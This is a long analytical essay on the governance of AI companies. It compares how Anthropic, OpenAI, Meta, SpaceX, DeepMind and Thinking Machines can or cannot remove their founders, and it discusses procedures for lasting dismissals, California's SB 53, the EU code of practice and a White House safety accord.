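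Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support this. The S-1 lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise, yet none of the four current trustees has made a career in it. One of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano, was an AI safety researcher, and he is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

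Bernanke and Shah have run or overseen large institutions, so they are well qualified to judge whether a chief executive has misled his board, which was the main charge against Altman. They are less qualified to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release. They would have to trust experts, many of whom work for Amodei, so if the board distrusted his answer to a technical question, it would need someone else who could check it.

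Jesse Fried, whose criticism of "mission guardians" covers Anthropic as well as OpenAI, worries about the opposite problem. He told Fortune (2026) that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's "could do whatever they wanted", however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". After Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states sold Unilever holdings worth almost $1 billion. Anthropic's shareholders can't easily remove the trustees either, but the trustees can't set policy as the Ben & Jerry's directors did. They would have to work through directors who must also weigh shareholders' interests, and the founders' three directors would argue against them in board meetings.

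Others see the structure as a useful experiment. Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who applied the idea of amoral drift to OpenAI, discussed it in those terms with Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast from the law publication Lawfare. The experiment changes an arrangement that failed at OpenAI, where the same few people had to choose the directors, judge the chief executive and withstand the reaction, all within a weekend. Anthropic's trustees can stay out of the daily argument and either support directors under pressure or replace them. Employees can object without wrecking the company. The founders have lasting power over part of the board, so they have less reason to treat every dispute as a fight for survival.

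Each of these groups is also a potential ally for the chief executive, which weakens this argument. Amodei could appeal to his fellow founders, the nominating committee, the employees or a hesitant trust director, and in several of the cases above he would need only one of them. The checks that make a rash dismissal less likely therefore also make a justified one harder.

The trust has never publicly removed a director, and its directors have never publicly tried to dismiss a chief executive, so its appointments are the only evidence of how it uses its power. It has recruited eminent people, but it also let its majority on the board lapse for at least five months in the year of the largest share offering on record. The trustees may simply have been looking for the right person. An empty seat does them no harm while they and the founders agree, but it could lose them the vote in a dispute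 over Amodei's job.

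## Companies whose founders cannot be removed

Four of Anthropic's directors could together dismiss Dario Amodei. At Meta and SpaceX, which both develop large AI models, the founders hold so many votes that nobody else could keep them out of their jobs for long. Under SpaceX's charter, the board also has no power to remove the founder.

### Mark Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, chairman and chief executive, holds 99.8 per cent of the Class B shares. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) puts his share of the total vote at 60.8 per cent in April, though he held about 13.5 per cent of the stock. His majority is larger in practice because many other shareholders don't vote. Based on the attendance figures Meta (2026) filed after its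 annual meeting in May, he had about 66 per cent of the votes present.

Eleven of the twelve directors elected at that meeting are independent under stock-exchange rules. Under ordinary company law, seven of the twelve could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive. But every seat comes up for election each year, and he alone decides who wins. He could replace the directors at the next annual meeting, and probably much sooner, and the new board would reappoint him. Employees, lenders and suppliers would know this from the day he was dismissed, so they would have little reason to cooperate with a successor.

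Other shareholders have repeatedly asked for one vote per share. In 2026, NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan proposed that Meta phase out the extra votes over about seven years, and said that 88 per cent of outside shareholders had backed the idea in 2025. The same level of support at the May meeting would have been about 30 per cent of the votes present. NorthStar cited a $214 billion fall in Meta's market value in October 2025, after investors became worried about its spending on AI. The board replied that the share structure lets managers concentrate on the long term. Its argument will be stronger if the spending pays off. Investors who think the spending is reckless can't change the policy, though they can sell their shares.

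Shareholders can still sue a founder they cannot remove. In November 2025, Zuckerberg and other Meta directors settled a shareholder lawsuit over privacy failures for $190 million. The settlement was one of the largest of its kind, but Zuckerberg remained in charge.

### Elon Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, so whoever runs SpaceX controls the Grok models. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before the company listed its shares, put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at 82.4 per cent. The charter protects him further. Only the holders of a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he owns about 92 per cent of the Class B shares. SpaceX's directors therefore have no authority to dismiss him, unlike Meta's directors, who have the formal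 authority to dismiss their founder but would gain nothing by using it.

The removal clause would matter most if Musk sold much of his stake. According to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), Class B shares lose their extra votes when their holders sell them, unless Musk is the buyer. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. The other holders had about 477 million Class B shares in June. If they kept them all, Musk would need only slightly more than 477 million to control the vote on his own removal, and he could sell the rest of his stake. Because Class B shares also elect 51 per cent of the directors, he would still choose most of the board.

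| | Zuckerberg at Meta | Musk at SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's stock | About 13.5% | About 46% |
| Share of all votes | 60.8% | 82.4% |
| Can the board dismiss him? | Yes, but he can replace the board | No |
| Smallest stake that would keep him secure | About 9% | Under 4% |

At that smallest stake, Musk would have about 22 per cent of SpaceX's total votes, but everyone else together could not dismiss him. He can also pass Class B shares, with their extra votes, to relatives and some trusts, so his heirs could inherit control.

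SpaceX's shareholders will find it much harder to sue than Meta's did. To bring a case on the company's behalf, they need 3 per cent of its shares, which would have cost about $53 billion at the expected offer price of $135. They must then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers, so a director who was merely careless about a dangerous product would probably not be liable.

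Before the listing, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, the officials responsible for three of America's largest public pension systems, objected to the arrangement in *Letter to SpaceX re*. They called it more restrictive than those at Meta, Alphabet or Snap, and "virtually unheard of" among large American companies. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) also wrote to SpaceX, defending "one share, one vote" on the ground that equal votes keep a board accountable to all its shareholders. However, nobody was deceived, because a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, had described the clause months before anyone could buy the shares on the stock market. This disclosure answers an investor's complaint about unfairness, but an AI model can also harm people who never bought the shares.

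### Google DeepMind's founder has a boss

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014, and still leads it, but as the head of a division. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and in 2021 the press reported that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merger gave him more responsibility, but it also confirmed that the parent company decides what he runs. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet, could reorganise the division again or replace Hassabis without a vote by anyone at DeepMind.

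DeepMind has already parted with one founder and given little explanation. In 2019 Mustafa Suleyman went on leave, and the company said only that he was taking time out after a hectic decade. He moved to Google a few months later. The press later reported that staff had complained about how he managed people, and he apologised. The episode caused no revolt or shortage of money. Hassabis stayed, which must have helped, and Google kept funding the company.

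Dismissing Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would be riskier because many researchers might follow him. But Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so its employees' shares would keep most of their value if he left. DeepMind's researchers would therefore not have the same financial reason to act together that OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

DeepMind's staff and mission lost their independence in exchange for this stability. Alphabet's board has no charitable purpose to enforce, and it can use the division commercially whenever it likes. Alphabet's own founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are also protected. They no longer manage the company, but their shares carry slightly more than half the votes. They could replace the directors who appoint Pichai, and no one else has the votes to remove them.

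### What the stock market's record shows

Supporters of founder control often point to share prices. The tables in *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) cover 9,253 American listings and compare the returns of companies with two or more classes of shares to those of companies with one. Ritter measures returns over the first three years of trading, or until the end of 2025 for the latest listings. The last column compares each company's return with that of an established company of similar size and with a similar ratio of book value to market value.

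| Listings, 1980 to 2024 | Companies | Average return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

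The 21-point gap in technology is large, but there is almost no gap in other industries once Ritter compares similar companies. If extra votes themselves improved management, they should also help companies outside technology, such as restaurant chains.

Selection could explain much of the difference. A founder whose company many investors want to own can insist on keeping control, while one who struggles to raise money has to accept ordinary shares. The strongest companies would then have dual-class shares because they were already strong. Lichtenberg notes that dual-class shares are especially common at the companies that most investors want to own.

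Timing also complicates the comparison. By Ritter's yearly counts, almost half of the dual-class technology companies listed between 2015 and 2024, compared with only 7 per cent of the single-class ones. Many of the single-class companies listed in the 1990s, and hundreds listed during the dot-com boom of 1999 and 2000. Comparing each company with its contemporaries removes some of this difference, but probably not all. The averages are also sensitive to a few very large gains. The dual-class group has only 309 companies, so one that rose tenfold would add almost 3 percentage points to its average.

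Even if extra votes did cause the higher returns, three years is a short time to judge a structure that may last for decades. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, found that dual-class companies started out with higher valuations than comparable single-class ones, but that this premium faded as they aged. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared companies whose dual-class structures were permanent with those whose structures had an expiry date. Seven or more years after listing, the companies with permanent structures traded at a significant discount to the others.

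A founder's special knowledge is worth most while the product is new and few outsiders understand it. Later the company needs different skills, and a founder who has sold many shares but kept the votes loses less money from his own mistakes. The research on sudden deaths supports this, since investors apparently thought some founders had stayed too long. Meta has been a listed company for 14 years, well past the period in which the evidence favours founder control. Anthropic's founders, whose Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, have only just entered that period.

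### What happens when investors replace founders

Venture capitalists replace founders often enough for economists to study the results. Start-ups that replaced a founder were less likely to reach a sale or a stock-market listing, but this doesn't show that replacement harmed them. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), the researchers' summary of their own work, explains that investors may act mainly when a start-up is already in trouble.

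*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) separates the two explanations by using changes in state law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. When a state enforces these agreements more strictly, fewer experienced executives are free to take over a start-up, so investors find it harder to replace a founder, however well or badly the company is doing. Fourteen states changed their rules between 1995 and 2016. Using only the differences in replacement that these changes produced, Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder improved a start-up's performance, the opposite of the result from the simple comparison.

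The study's method assumes that the laws affected start-ups only through the supply of new executives. This is debatable, because the laws also affect how easily start-ups can hire engineers. The result also applies best to cases where a good successor was available and investors would otherwise have kept the founder. A sale or listing is the outcome venture capitalists want, so the study can't show how replacing a founder affects a public mission.

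Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, found a more negative effect in Britain, where a government policy to support businesses in particular areas gave some managers better opportunities outside their companies. Young firms that lost senior managers as a result did significantly worse, apparently because they struggled to replace them.

The studies' findings are consistent if the outcome depends on who chooses the timing of a departure. The investors in Ewens and Marx's study replaced founders when they could find a successor, while the firms in Wang's study lost people they would have preferred to keep. OpenAI's directors chose when to act in 2023, but they had no successor who would stay in the job, and they then risked losing nearly everyone else. The research supports giving investors or directors the power to replace a founder, but it gives no reason to expect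 a good result when they use that power unprepared.

### Thinking Machines Lab and Barret Zoph

A chief executive whom the board cannot remove can still lose a co-founder. Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and her vote on its board reportedly outweighs all the others combined. On 14 January 2026, she announced on X that the company had "parted ways with" Barret Zoph, her co-founder and chief technology officer. Her post, which appears in Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026), named Soumith Chintala as his successor but gave no reason for the departure.

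Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, soon announced that Zoph was joining OpenAI with two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. She wrote that this had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Her remark suggests that Zoph was arranging to leave before Murati's post. But "parted ways" could mean that Zoph resigned or was dismissed, and it is unclear from the two statements which happened. Neowin counted John Schulman, the chief scientist, as the only other key founder still at Murati's startup.

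The announcement was as brief as OpenAI's in 2023, but nobody organised a campaign to bring Zoph back. Murati remained in charge, had a successor ready and controlled the board, so a petition would have been pointless. People who preferred to work with Zoph could follow him, and several did in the wave of departures Kahn and Goldman describe.

Losing such people early may do lasting damage. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) studied American start-ups in which an employee died prematurely, because a death is unlikely to result from the company's prospects. When the employee had joined in the first year, revenue and employment were lower for at least ten years, while the death of someone who joined later caused only a small, temporary decline. The people who left Thinking Machines were early joiners or founders, and they took their knowledge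 to a competitor. However, most start-ups in such data are small, ordinary businesses, and a company with Murati's money and reputation can recruit replacements more easily.

Thinking Machines was still operating under Murati months later. Zoph, who was running OpenAI's sales of AI to businesses, left OpenAI again after five months (Field, 2026, *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*).

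### The price of protecting a founder

A company that protects its founder from removal avoids a sudden dismissal by the board, but it has no internal remedy if the founder's judgement fails.

Protecting a founder from removal can benefit more than the founder. A founder who controls the votes can hold back a profitable model for a year because he thinks it is unsafe, and shareholders can't replace him with someone who will release it. Suppliers and employees can plan on him staying. In 2023, OpenAI's board put the company through a crisis by dismissing its chief executive, who then returned to the job. It may be better not to attempt a dismissal if powerful outsiders will reverse it.

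Protecting a founder from removal serves the company's mission only as well as the founder does. If he can refuse to release a dangerous model, he can also insist on releasing one over the objections of every director. He may become ill, surround himself with flatterers or change his mind about what the company is for. Directors who can't dismiss him have little to threaten him with if he ignores their questions, and less reason to ask them. The remaining checks come from outside the board, but regulators and courts are usually slow, and a mass departure of staff or lenders could wreck the company before it changed the founder's mind.

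Whether companies should protect their founders from dismissal depends partly on whether dismissals last. As an invented example, suppose that boards at 100 companies dismiss nine founders, six of whom had become dangerous and three of whom were doing well. Count 10 points of benefit for each dangerous founder who stays out, 4 points of harm for each good one who stays out, and 1 point of harm for the disruption of each dismissal. If all nine dismissals stand, the power to dismiss is worth 60 − 12 − 9 = 39 points. If staff and investors reverse two-thirds of the dismissals in each group, it is worth 20 − 4 − 9 = 7 points. If the disruption of each dismissal counts for 2 points in that case, the total falls to −2, and the companies would have done better to protect their founders. Altman's return therefore doesn't by itself justify making a founder impossible to remove, since it might equally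 be a reason to make dismissals more likely to last.

The evidence supports temporary protection for founders much better than permanent protection. Young companies may benefit from temporary protection, and investors who want a say later can ask for an expiry date before they buy. The seven-year phase-out that NorthStar proposed for Meta is also the Council of Institutional Investors' standard recommendation. SpaceX's arrangement is the hardest to defend, because Musk's protection has no fixed end and could continue even if he sold more than 90% of his stake.

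## What a lasting and accountable removal would require

A company that can dismiss its founder also needs a way to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's directors had the votes in 2023 but gave in within five days. Nvidia's directors prepared better and held out for 11 days. A procedure can change what staff, investors and governments know and stand to lose in the first few days, when most of them decide whether to accept the dismissal, though it can't take away their leverage.

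### Building the case

The directors should keep a written record of their concerns from the first incident. For each one they should note the date, who witnessed it, what documents exist and how the chief executive would probably reply. The best entries concern the directors' own dealings with him. If they ask him a question in writing and later find that his answer was false, they can publish that evidence without exposing an employee. Toner's complaint that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media drew on the board's own experience, while Sutskever's memo relied mostly on other people's messages. Keeping the record as they go takes directors little time, but it makes their concerns harder to keep secret, because a court can order them to hand it over and a chief executive who sits on the board can normally read its papers.

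The directors then need their own law firm, since the company's lawyers report to the chief executive. Foley & Lardner, which sells this kind of advice, points out that outside advisers handle such crises dozens of times a year, and that Delaware courts look favourably on directors who consult them extensively. The lawyers would be most useful for sorting the charges by how safely they could check each one. In 2023 they could have quietly questioned Murati and people who had left OpenAI. Questioning Jason Kwon or Brad Lightcap, who still worked for Altman, would have carried a serious risk that he would hear of it. The directors would then have known which charges they could rely on at once and which had to wait. This work takes weeks, and more people have to be told about the possible removal.

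People also have to believe the board. Foley & Lardner thought six directors rather few for a company worth $86 billion, and found that none had deep experience of corporate governance. In *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023), Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on more than 25 boards, says companies do better with a larger board and a mix of experience. OpenAI's board had three empty seats, and the four directors who removed Altman could probably have used their majority to fill them first with people as well known as Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. But they would have had to tell each candidate why they were adding directors, and any candidate might have refused or told Altman.

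The choice of chair also matters. OpenAI's directors had to act without their chair, Brockman, because he was Altman's closest ally. OpenAI has since given the job to an outsider. Anthropic's chair is Daniela Amodei, so directors who wanted to dismiss her brother would face the same difficulty.

The order of the steps affects how likely the founder is to find out early. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance each week of accidentally revealing the plan to the founder. Four directors and two lawyers work on the case for five weeks, the successor joins them for a sixth, and ten partners and senior employees hear on the last day. That is about 38 person-weeks of secrecy, which gives the founder a 1 − 0.99³⁸, or 32 per cent, chance of finding out early. If all 17 people know from the start, the chance is 64 per cent. The steps that involve the most people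 should therefore come last and take hours, not weeks.

### Suspension and a successor who will stay

Directors need less proof to suspend a chief executive on full pay than to dismiss him, because they only have to show there is something to investigate. They can act sooner, then finish their interviews openly and hear his side, which OpenAI's old board did not do. Employees who expect a finding in six weeks also have less reason to resign right away.

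However, a suspended founder has six weeks to organise, and if he keeps his board seat he can lobby the people judging him. If OpenAI's four directors had suspended Altman but left him and Brockman on the board, it would have split three to three when Sutskever changed his mind. The suspension would have continued, but the directors could not have dismissed Altman, and one more vote would have reinstated him. Market Basket's directors suspended Arthur Demoulas before dismissing him, and their decision stood. But supermarket staff had few better places to go, while rivals would have tried to hire OpenAI's researchers throughout the investigation.

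The directors should agree beforehand on who will run the company from the hour of the suspension. Agreeing to take the job isn't enough, as Murati's case showed. The successor should also have seen the evidence, heard a realistic forecast of the reaction, and approved a statement that she is willing to make to the staff in her own name. This makes secrecy harder, since the successor usually works closely with the person she will replace. It can also cast doubt on the evidence. Murati had supplied most of Sutskever's screenshots and then got Altman's job, so a sceptical colleague could have thought she had plotted for it. A director with management experience who promises to serve for a few months avoids that problem, though the staff may not know or trust him.

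### The first day

The board should tell essential partners about the removal before announcing it publicly. At OpenAI in 2023 the main one was Microsoft, and today there might be half a dozen computing suppliers and lenders to tell. A day's notice would let a partner ask questions and prepare its own customers, but it would also let the partner warn the founder, ask the board to wait, or start planning to hire the staff. The board probably can't safely give more than an hour or two.

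A company can do more to protect itself by negotiating before a crisis. It could ask suppliers to promise that deliveries and agreed payments will continue for, say, 90 days after any change of chief executive. The suppliers would want something in return, perhaps a higher price. The directors might also want a partner to promise not to hire the company's employees, since Microsoft's job offer did much to defeat OpenAI's board in 2023. But such a promise can break antitrust law because it holds down pay, and it would keep the company together by making it harder for employees to leave.

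When a board removes a founder, staff need to know the same day that their pay, visas and share sales are safe. OpenAI's board could have promised that pay and visas were safe. Thrive was funding the tender offer for staff shares, so the board could have promised that sale only if the agreement had required Thrive to go ahead no matter who ran the company. A buyer who gives up the right to walk away will pay less for the shares. But if every share sale includes this requirement, it won't reveal that the board is planning a removal.

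The departure model shows how much such a promise might help to keep staff. Suppose an employee who stays is certain to sell half her stake, and a rival offers her a job worth 90 per cent of the whole stake. If p is the company's chance of survival, staying is worth 0.5 + 0.5p of the stake, so leaving pays only when p falls below 80 per cent. Without the promise, the threshold was 90 per cent. On the earlier assumption that half the signers intend to leave, the rush to leave would start at 308 signatures instead of 154. About 500 people had signed by Monday morning, so the promise would have slowed the revolt but probably not stopped it.

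Timing matters less, but it is easy to change. OpenAI's board announced the dismissal on a Friday afternoon. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor whom MacLellan interviewed, said this deprived employees of the time and space to take in the news, and that it "just looks fishy". If the board had announced it on a Tuesday morning, the new chief executive could have spent the day answering questions in the office, instead of leaving people to spend a weekend on social media.

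### Reasons at three levels

The directors should give their full file to a reviewer who has some power over the result. For a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation, this could be a state attorney general. Elsewhere it could be a retired judge whom the company names in advance. The reviewer could have the right to send the decision back to the board for a fresh vote, or the directors could promise in writing to resign if the reviewer finds that they acted without good grounds. Without this power, the directors are only explaining themselves to the reviewer. The drawbacks for the directors are that they lose control, because the reviewer may find against them, and that the file becomes more likely to leak.

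The directors should give senior staff and the main partners a confidential summary that afternoon, including two or three of the best-supported examples. The summary will probably reach the press within days, so it should contain nothing the directors couldn't defend publicly. They need only give the public the general charge, the reviewer's name and a date for the findings.

### The procedure in November 2023

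| Step | Might it have changed the result? | Would Altman have heard sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Written record of first-hand incidents | Somewhat, since the board would have had examples to publish | No |
| Independent counsel | Somewhat, by removing the weakest charges | Possibly |
| Three more directors | Possibly, if staff and investors respected them | Quite likely |
| Suspension | Possibly, because staff could have waited for a finding | Not before the day, but he would have had weeks to organise |
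| A committed successor | Yes, more than any other step | Possibly, though Murati already knew of the complaints |
| Notice to Microsoft | Hard to say, because it might have helped Altman | Very likely, if it came days ahead |
| Guaranteed pay and share sales | Somewhat, but not alone | No, if already in the sale agreement |
| Reasons for staff leaders that afternoon | Yes | No |

The steps that would have helped most would have revealed little. If Murati had agreed to tell the staff in person on Friday that she had seen the evidence, and had promised to stay, many of them might have waited. Loyalty and money would still have given them reasons to side with Altman, but they would also have had a reason to hesitate and somebody inside the company to follow.

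She might well have refused. She shared many of the complaints but never said she wanted Altman gone. If she had refused, the directors would have learned on Thursday, rather than Sunday, that they lacked her support, and they could have kept Altman and demanded changes. One reason to have a procedure is to prevent dismissals that would fail.

Telling Microsoft well in advance is the most doubtful step. Nadella wanted to keep the researchers together and away from Google, and he might have decided that saving Altman's job was the best way to do it. Foley & Lardner criticised the board for failing to build consensus with Microsoft. But if a board needs its largest investor's consent, that investor has a veto, which OpenAI's structure was meant to prevent.

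Nvidia's board had prepared better and still reversed itself, so preparation does not guarantee that a removal will last. It probably helps when staff and investors are unsure, but does much less against powerful people who have made up their minds.

### Rules a company could adopt in advance

A company can also write limits on dismissal into its charter or bylaws. Most of the obvious limits help either the founder or the board, and several would have changed the voting arithmetic in 2023.

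| Rule | Effect in November 2023 | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nine directors, simple majority | Four votes would have been one short | Whoever fills the extra seats |
| Two-thirds vote | Four of six was exactly enough | Founder |
| Three-quarters vote | The dismissal would have needed five votes and failed | Founder, strongly |
| Dismissal only for cause | The board would have had to prove charges it had not checked | Founder, strongly |
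| Reasons to staff within 48 hours | Due on Sunday, the day before the letter | A board with good evidence, or a founder facing a board without it |
| Public reasons within 30 days | Due almost four weeks after Altman's return | The public, more than either side |
| Outside review with a published summary | This happened, but the new board hired the lawyers | Whoever chooses the reviewer |

A larger board makes it harder for a few people to act rashly and for outsiders to frighten enough directors into reversing a decision. It also gives a founder more potential allies, which is why Sutskever waited until departures had shrunk the board.

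Supermajority rules most weaken a board's power to dismiss a founder where different groups choose the directors. Anthropic's trust elects four of seven directors, so a two-thirds rule, which requires five votes, would let the founders' three directors block any dismissal of Dario Amodei. On the nine-member board of OpenAI's business, the same rule would raise the number of votes needed from five to six. A company could instead require a supermajority to reverse a dismissal in the first few months. But this would not have stopped OpenAI's board from reinstating Altman, because by the end even the directors who had opposed his return agreed to it.

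If a board can dismiss a founder only for cause, the founder can ask a court to find that he is still chief executive, and for months employees and banks might not know whose instructions to follow. In an ordinary executive contract, the "cause" clause usually determines only how much severance a dismissed person receives. A rule requiring cause for dismissal would force directors to check their evidence, which OpenAI's directors needed to do. But it would also protect a founder who has lost everyone's trust without doing anything a judge would call misconduct.

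A deadline for giving reasons doesn't change the board's voting rules. It has to fall within two or three days to affect whether a dismissal lasts, because OpenAI's employees had made up their minds by then in 2023. A later deadline can still serve accountability, but only if it continues to apply when the founder returns. OpenAI and Nvidia both reinstated a chief executive after questions about his candour, and neither fully explained why its directors were satisfied. The duty to give reasons should therefore cover reversals as well as dismissals, and the company should choose its reviewer before anyone knows which side will win.

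The best arrangement is probably a board of about nine, with an independent chair, that can dismiss a founder by simple majority without cause, gives staff its reasons early, and has its decision reviewed by someone chosen in advance. This leaves the directors free to act but makes careless decisions less likely. A founder with a controlling block of votes could still refuse all of these terms.

### California's whistleblower law

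Rules from outside the company deal mainly with the safety of AI models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the most detailed American example. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) puts the heaviest duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

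The law also gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive. A large developer must let certain employees report such dangers anonymously within the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) explains that the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. An employee who knew that the chief executive had misinformed the board about safety processes, as Toner said Altman had, could now alert the directors through this channel, though the law would not stop the company from showing the report to the chief executive.

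The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes gaps in the protection. Employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law are protected only if they are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. Contractors and board members are not covered. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but must have "reasonable cause" to believe what they report to be protected from retaliation. Someone who passed on unchecked stories, as Sutskever did, might meet only the good-faith test. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue and, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill, recover attorney's fees if they win.

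SB 53 would not cover most of a leadership dispute. A chief executive who sets colleagues against each other or conceals a financial interest from the board may be unfit for the job without creating a catastrophic risk. The law covers reports to managers, the state attorney general and federal authorities, and gives outside evaluators no protection of their own. It would therefore do little for an employee such as Tomek Korbak, whose dispute with OpenAI concerned his communication with an outside auditor.

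One provision bars a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If directors dismissed a founder for concealing such a risk and then announced that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety, they could expose the company to a penalty of up to $1 million. But they could still say nothing, and the public would learn little from the safety reports, because California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

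### Europe's code and the White House accord

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by groups that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired, commits companies that sign it to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level, from the teams that build models to a board or other independent body that oversees them. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include open challenge to decisions, yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against staff who take concerns to the authorities.

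The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the code is optional because companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, access a model or order its recall. It can therefore ask whether anyone was responsible for a risk and whether that person could do the job. Neither the code nor those powers determine who should be chief executive.

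The White House obtained voluntary commitments from six companies on 29 September 2026. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signatories as the chief executives of Nvidia, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

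The companies agreed on dates in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee's deadline is softer, as the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

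The board committee is the part most relevant to a leadership dispute. Its members could compare the chief executive's account with an auditor's. If he told them a control worked and the auditor found that it didn't, they would have a specific, documented reason to distrust him. But the auditor checks models and controls, and nobody has agreed to audit whether a chief executive tells his directors about his investments, his plans or his quarrels with colleagues, which were a large part of the case against Altman.

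A committee's power to act on bad findings also depends on the company. OpenAI's directors could respond to a damning audit by dismissing Altman. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace them. SpaceX's directors could send Musk their objections but could not dismiss him.

### *Who Can Say No?*

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company has control over its AI systems only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, and must answer for failing to do so. The paper calls for every AI company to state publicly who inside it can say no, who outside it checks its decisions, and what happens when it builds systems faster than anyone can check them.

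They set four requirements for an answer. It must name the person who is responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, or admit that nobody has, because they regard an untested power as only a claim.

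A company could begin alone by publishing these answers. It would then sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the right to halt large training runs, releases or the use of autonomous agents. All participating companies would pay into one fund, so that none paid its own supervisor directly. The last stage would be legislation, which is needed because a company could withdraw from a contract to avoid an expensive halt.

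The proposals concern decisions about AI systems, but the same test is useful for the power to dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board has used that power once, and outsiders reversed the result. The directors whom Anthropic's trust elects have never publicly tried to dismiss one. SpaceX's board cannot remove Musk. A board can't rehearse a real dismissal, but it could send the chief executive on leave for a month and put the chosen deputy in charge. The board would then learn whether the deputy could run the company and whether the directors still got the information they needed.

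A power to stop a model could also make some dismissals unnecessary, because directors who distrust a founder's judgement about one release could halt that release and keep the founder. Employees would lose some revenue from the delay, but they would have much less reason to revolt than if they had lost their leader. OpenAI's safety committee has already asked for two delays and met no resistance, which is at least some evidence that its power works. However, halting a release does not help when directors can no longer believe anything the founder tells them.

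Rosenbacke and colleagues propose having someone challenge each important decision before it takes effect, and keeping a record of the challenger's arguments and the decision-maker's replies. OpenAI's directors could have asked a fellow director or a lawyer to argue for keeping Altman. That person would surely have asked why nobody had spoken to Kwon or Lightcap. This step would have taken a few days and hardly compromised secrecy, and it belongs in the procedure after the lawyers' work and before the vote.

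The demand for one named person to be responsible for the decision suits a board less well. Company law gives a group the power to dismiss partly because one person is easier to bribe, flatter or frighten. Stating how each director voted and who led the work would serve the same purpose without giving one person the decision.

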